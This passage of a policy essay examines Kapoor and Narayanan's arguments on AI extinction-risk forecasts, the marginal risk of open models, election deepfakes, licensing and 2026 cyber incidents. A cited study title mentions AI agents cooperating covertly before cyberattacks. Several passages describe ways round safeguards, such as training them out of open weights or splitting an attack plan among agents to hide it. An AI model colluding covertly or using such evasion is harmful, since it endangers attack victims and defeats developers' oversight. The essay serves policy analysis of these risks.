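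The number falls again, to roughly 1,400 or 1,000, if every question is about a rare event. Detecting gross exaggeration would take even fewer questions. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call systematic overestimation of rare risks "empirically undetectable".

A weaker version of their practical point still holds. The tournament had 172 questions, far fewer than 100,000, and few were about events as rare as the test requires. Someone could build a test of rare events, but it would have to use ordinary ones, such as unusual weather or bank failures, and a person who judges those well might still judge AI badly. Their case rests mainly on the argument about reference classes, and the trillion figure adds little to it.

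Forecasts for 2100 also take too long to check. The tournament's organisers dealt with this partly by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts, which had worked well for forecasting the effects of Covid policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this works when there is little evidence to find, because people may just guess near the last published median.

### Are the estimates too high?

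Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk are biased upward. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, which makes it easy for them to imagine it changing the world for the worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community. Forecasters overlap with effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously, so worried people may be more likely to take up forecasting.

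Selection can also make researchers' estimates too low, because people who think AI is very dangerous may avoid a career in building it, as Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons the risk might be underestimated, but they find them less persuasive and set them aside because, they say, the people asking for restrictions carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it gives no reason to think the true risk is lower than the estimates.

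They also blame the logarithmic score, under which anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens loses infinitely many points. They argue that an unsure forecaster should therefore report the high end of their range. This is partly a mistake, because the best report is the average of the range, as their footnote explains. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should say about 0.5%, which is also the number a policymaker needs to weigh expected losses.

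### What later forecasts show

The first results from the tournament support both sides. By 2025, 38 of its questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on extinction. This directly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the track records gave no indication of whose long-range estimates to believe.

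Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so more. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who relied on the extinction estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters'. These scores don't support that preference, and on AI the experts were more accurate.

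Forecasters who worry about AI have also done well on short-range questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a group in which three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks in AI research were mostly accurate. This makes it harder to dismiss them as overrating AI in general, but accuracy on benchmarks does not test a forecast of extinction.

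The estimates have not converged in newer surveys. The table lists three surveys alongside the tournament: a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, whose median is reported by Kestin and Soares; *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026); and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
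| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
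| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

The rows measure different things, so they do not show a trend. The 25% comes from 59 people at a conference on existential risk, a group likely to give high numbers, and even their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an hour-long event where Soares argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose by only six points and most people did not change their answers.

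The 2026 panel's estimates come closest to being useful to a government, because they show what the experts think the risk depends on. The experts expect rapid AI progress to make a catastrophe five times as likely, mainly because society would have less time to adapt. That ratio is no easier to check than the probabilities themselves, but officials can watch how fast AI is progressing.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of outcomes such as benchmark scores or economic effects, where forecasters soon find out who was right. Narayanan, though not Kapoor, is a co-author of Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which introduced this panel of 339 experts. The experts' median forecast was that AI would assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the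 panel's experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact on society by 2040, the superforecasters by more.

### Acting without a number

Forecasters have defended the use of probabilities in policy because words like "unlikely" mean different things to different people, whereas a number can be compared, revised and later used to judge the forecaster. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. That is a good argument for forecasting wars, which have precedents and outcomes that are soon known. It is less clear that numbers improve communication about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only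 15%.

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability is a degree of belief and any event can have one. As a charge against the essay this mostly misses, since he and Narayanan accept such probabilities in principle. A related objection is harder to answer. Suppose a restriction costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk of a loss *L*. On a plain cost-benefit view it is worth having if the probability of that loss is greater than

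$$\frac{C}{rL}$$

If the restriction would halve the risk of extinction and do a thousandth as much harm as extinction would, it is worth adopting when the risk is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it because nobody can justify a probability is still acting as if the risk were below 0.2%, which is lower than both median estimates from the tournament.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a government needs more than a favourable calculation to justify restricting people's freedom. They warn that if extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, even a tiny probability of it would justify almost anything, as in Pascal's wager, where a small chance of eternal reward is supposed to be reason enough to believe in God. The formula also depends on *r*, which is as uncertain as the risk itself. A reader of the essay adds that nobody can say what the risk would be without any safety effort,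 because companies make AI controllable as part of making it useful.

These are good reasons to distrust the calculation, but they do not settle who should bear the burden of proof. A government can normally wait for evidence before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor concede at the start of the essay that when the risk is extinction, waiting may leave it too late to act.

Another reader points out that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusion. They end by asserting that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. If the evidence is too thin to support an estimate of 3%, it is too thin to support this forecast. The unreliability of the estimates cannot show that restrictions are unnecessary, so the claim needs the separate argument they promised to make in a later essay.

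Their alternative is to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A measure whose everyday benefits cover its cost passes this test whatever the probability of extinction, but it may be far too weak if the risk is 10%. A government choosing between that measure and a costly one that would halve the risk still has to judge how large the risk is.

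## Why he prefers resilience to restricting AI models

Kapoor judges an AI model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to existing dangers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that produce text or images, and open ones are also called open-weight models.

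### A test for marginal risk

The test has six steps. The table applies them to the fear that a chatbot could help someone start a pandemic, using points from the paper and from Kapoor's later essays with Narayanan:

| Step | Question | Biological information |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | An untrained person asks about dangerous pathogens |
| Existing risk | How large is the danger without open models? | Much of the same information is already on the web |
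| Existing defences | What already stands in the way? | Controls on materials; the need for equipment and laboratory skill |
| Evidence of added risk | What does the model change? | Two 2024 studies found no significant gain in access to information over the web |
| Ease of defence | Could new defences cope with the added risk? | Suppliers can screen orders more closely |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could change the answer? | Later models might help with more than finding facts |

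Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk of open models depends on the kind of misuse. The risk was low for models that search software for security flaws, because attackers and defenders had both used automated tools for years. It was considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and the adapted model is much easier to use than Photoshop. Such models run on a laptop or a phone, so they recommend acting against the people who distribute the adapted models and the images.

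Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, one for each common fear about open models. Only the study of child sexual abuse material fully covered every step. The study of biological risk, for example, didn't compare the model with the web or assess what a would-be attacker could do without it. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but on its own it doesn't show that open models make society less safe.

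They also grant that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. A developer can stop distributing the model but can't recall existing copies, see how people use them, or stop people from training away the safeguards. The paper acknowledges that its test cannot weigh benefits against risks or account for dangers nobody has thought of. Those gaps matter more when a decision, such as releasing weights, can't be reversed.

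Kapoor says in his research summary that AI companies have used the test to decide whether to release open models, and that policymakers have cited this work more than 50 times. Other groups have taken it up. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists all six steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also uses the comparison, but warns that a check on release day can't determine how much harm a model will do after users have modified it.

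The result can also depend on the baseline. If developers compare each new model only with the last one, each increase in risk may look small even as the total grows.

### What 78 election deepfakes showed

Kapoor and Narayanan applied the same reasoning to politics in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For instance, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

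For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. Whoever made the robocall that imitated Joe Biden and told people not to vote could have used a human impersonator. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the supply of false content was never the main limit on misinformation. People mostly believe and share falsehoods that fit what they already think, and AI does little to change the demand for them.

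The study is good evidence that deepfakes did not overwhelm the 2024 elections, but it did not measure their effect on voters. Its cost estimates are for single items, whereas AI saves the most money for someone who wants thousands. The database was also incomplete, though a later count cited in CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* is still small, at 215 deceptive deepfakes across 50 countries.

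*Generative Propaganda* (2025) explains how people used deepfakes differently. It found that influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because they wanted to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If that is right, the calm of 2024 depended partly on laws and norms and might not last where those are weak.

### Defences outside the model

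Even a perfectly obedient model could help a criminal. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, so Narayanan and Kapoor put the main defences where the attack arrives, in spam filters, web browsers and operating systems.

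They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. They also listed sexual images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still think many developers are right to block all nude images, because users lose much less from that than from blocking all emails. The argument therefore depends on how much legitimate use a refusal would prevent. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe similarly argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others elsewhere.

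The phishing example also applies better to a model that writes one message than to an agent that carries out a whole attack, because the agent has access to much more of the plan. An attacker can still hide the plan by dividing the work among several agents, but that takes more effort and skill.

Alignment works better against accidents than against deliberate misuse. A user who gets an unwanted biased or toxic answer isn't trying to defeat the chatbot's training. Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment with reducing such answers and deterring casual wrongdoers, but they expect a determined attacker to get around it or make only innocent-looking requests.

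Kapoor acknowledges that closed models have one safety advantage, because the developer can monitor their use. The developer can recognise a criminal more easily from hundreds of past requests than by judging each request as it comes in, and can then close the account. How well this worked was unclear in 2024 because companies published little about it.

### The case against nonproliferation

Kapoor and Narayanan have opposed licences for advanced AI since 2023. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argued that criminals would ignore a licensing rule, so governments would have to watch the data centres where developers train models. This monitoring would get harder every year as training became cheaper. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They thought licensing would buy "a few years of time"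 at most.

At the rate in that example, costs halve about every 15 months, so the cost of training a $100 million model would take more than eight years to fall to $1 million. Open models have caught up much faster because well-funded companies, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and widely available ones at a few months. The need for rival governments to agree is now the main obstacle to nonproliferation, more than the falling cost of training.

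They also argue that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. A licensing rule could be impossible to enforce and still stifle competition if honest firms obey it and criminals don't. The surviving companies would have more say over what chatbots may discuss, and a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products built on it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this risk to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Windows.

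Nonproliferation also depends on a single barrier. If someone steals a model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train one, a society that relied on keeping models scarce has little else to protect it. That society would also have given fewer outside researchers the deep access they need to study the danger.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider some restrictions worse than others. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they consider a measure more extreme if it takes effect before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They call US export controls on chips a modest step. As a warning, they cite encryption, which the US government once tried to keep from spreading. It opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. The restrictions later ended, and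 encryption became the basis of online banking.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the opposing case that all nations have an interest in keeping dangerous AI capabilities from rogue actors. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that one part of their programme, which includes encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control if anyone built one. They advise governments to pursue that part cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model after its release, so changing course would affect only later models.

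### What resilience involves

Kapoor and Narayanan want to make society more resilient to cyberattacks through AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and through rewards for people who report flaws in their systems. They propose defending against biological attacks with better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps in these controls. Many of these measures would be worth having even without AI.

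Kapoor and Narayanan also propose early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. These measures are harder to carry out than restrictions because they need legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. They admit that the US government is bad at this and call its record so far "underwhelming". They regard this as a reason to fix ordinary policymaking, but it is also a reason to doubt that the defences will be ready in time.

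Outsiders need information to know which defences are working. Kapoor helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they disclose, and he and Narayanan want companies to report how people misuse their models. They also support a safe harbour, which would legally protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They think these researchers should lead the search for dangerous uses, because developers have little reason to look for uses they could not prevent. People on both sides of the debate support transparency and safe harbours, but as of May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action on either.

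### Tests of the argument in 2026

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a hard case for this position. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, through Project Glasswing. According to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the model found a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system and produced 181 usable attacks on the Firefox browser. Epoch AI's review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), estimated that its ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much it helped in practice to discover them.

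Kapoor and Narayanan called Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They accepted that restricting access might help briefly, but expected open models to follow within months. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, security executive Alex Stamos called the programme "really necessary" and said defenders had about six months. In June, Anthropic offered the public a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

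The 2024 paper's finding of low marginal risk in cybersecurity depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the latest tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. In April, defenders had better access because Anthropic kept everyone else out. This is an argument for some temporary restrictions, but it is also an example of the concentration of power that Kapoor worries about. As Fortune (2026) noted, one company was effectively deciding who could use one of the most advanced hacking tools ever built.

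The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

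This supports Kapoor's choice of defence, and the resold access shows that criminals can get hold of closed models too. But it also means that the marginal risk of open models in cybersecurity is no longer clearly low. An attack that costs less can reach more victims, including the schools and hospitals that have not adopted good practice. Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, was worried enough to write *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a wave of serious security flaws in October. He took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

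Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried to limit misuse of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the gain. Narayanan and Kapoor had classed a similar technique, making a model "forget" abilities with both good and bad uses, as a form of nonproliferation that also weakens defenders. The small effect supports their doubts about safeguards inside models. The baseline also matters, because the model adds little compared with the best closed models but a great deal compared with Moonshot's previous one.

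The evidence from biology is more reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues report a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks, which fits Kapoor's view that information is not the main barrier. But the trial does not rule out a small effect, and because it tested novices using mid-2025 models, it provides little evidence about experts or the much stronger models of late 2026.

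The US government moved towards the licensing that Kapoor opposes. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let officials examine top models up to 30 days before release. Commenting on a rumoured version of the order, Kapoor and Narayanan had called such testing a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

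Kapoor and Narayanan had warned in May that governments pursuing nonproliferation would keep demanding more power. The withdrawal is one example, although it lasted less than three weeks. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House chose not to publish its framework. This secrecy is harder to defend than the withdrawal, because the public cannot judge whether the White House's restrictions are justified.

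### Can defences keep pace?

Kapoor's critics worry most that AI will improve too suddenly for defenders to keep up. The journalist Derek Thompson argues that dangerous abilities can surprise even a model's developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. *Quick thoughts about Mythos* describes the Mythos model's progress in hacking as this kind of sudden improvement.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that they do not expect a smooth transition. In the internet's early years, teenagers could bring down major websites, and for a time attackers had the advantage. Defenders recovered through better software, automated testing and faster repairs, without restricting who could own a computer. If restrictions on AI can provide only a few extra months, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to use that time to build resilience, because the damage will be worse if the restrictions fail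 and no other defenses are ready.

That is a strong argument for investing in resilience but a weaker one against restrictions. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats the two as complements. Kapoor's account of slow diffusion also applies to defenders, since a hospital may take years to replace its software.

The value of a delay therefore depends on who has to act. A few companies can repair a browser or an operating system for billions of people within months, so holding back a model like Mythos for that long can prevent a lot of harm. The same delay does much less for thousands of small hospitals and town governments, which need the money and staff that Kapoor recommends. Biology is different again, because society could recover from early computer worms but might not recover from an engineered pandemic. Even a small chance that a model adds serious biological risk is a reason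 to test it thoroughly before anyone publishes its weights.
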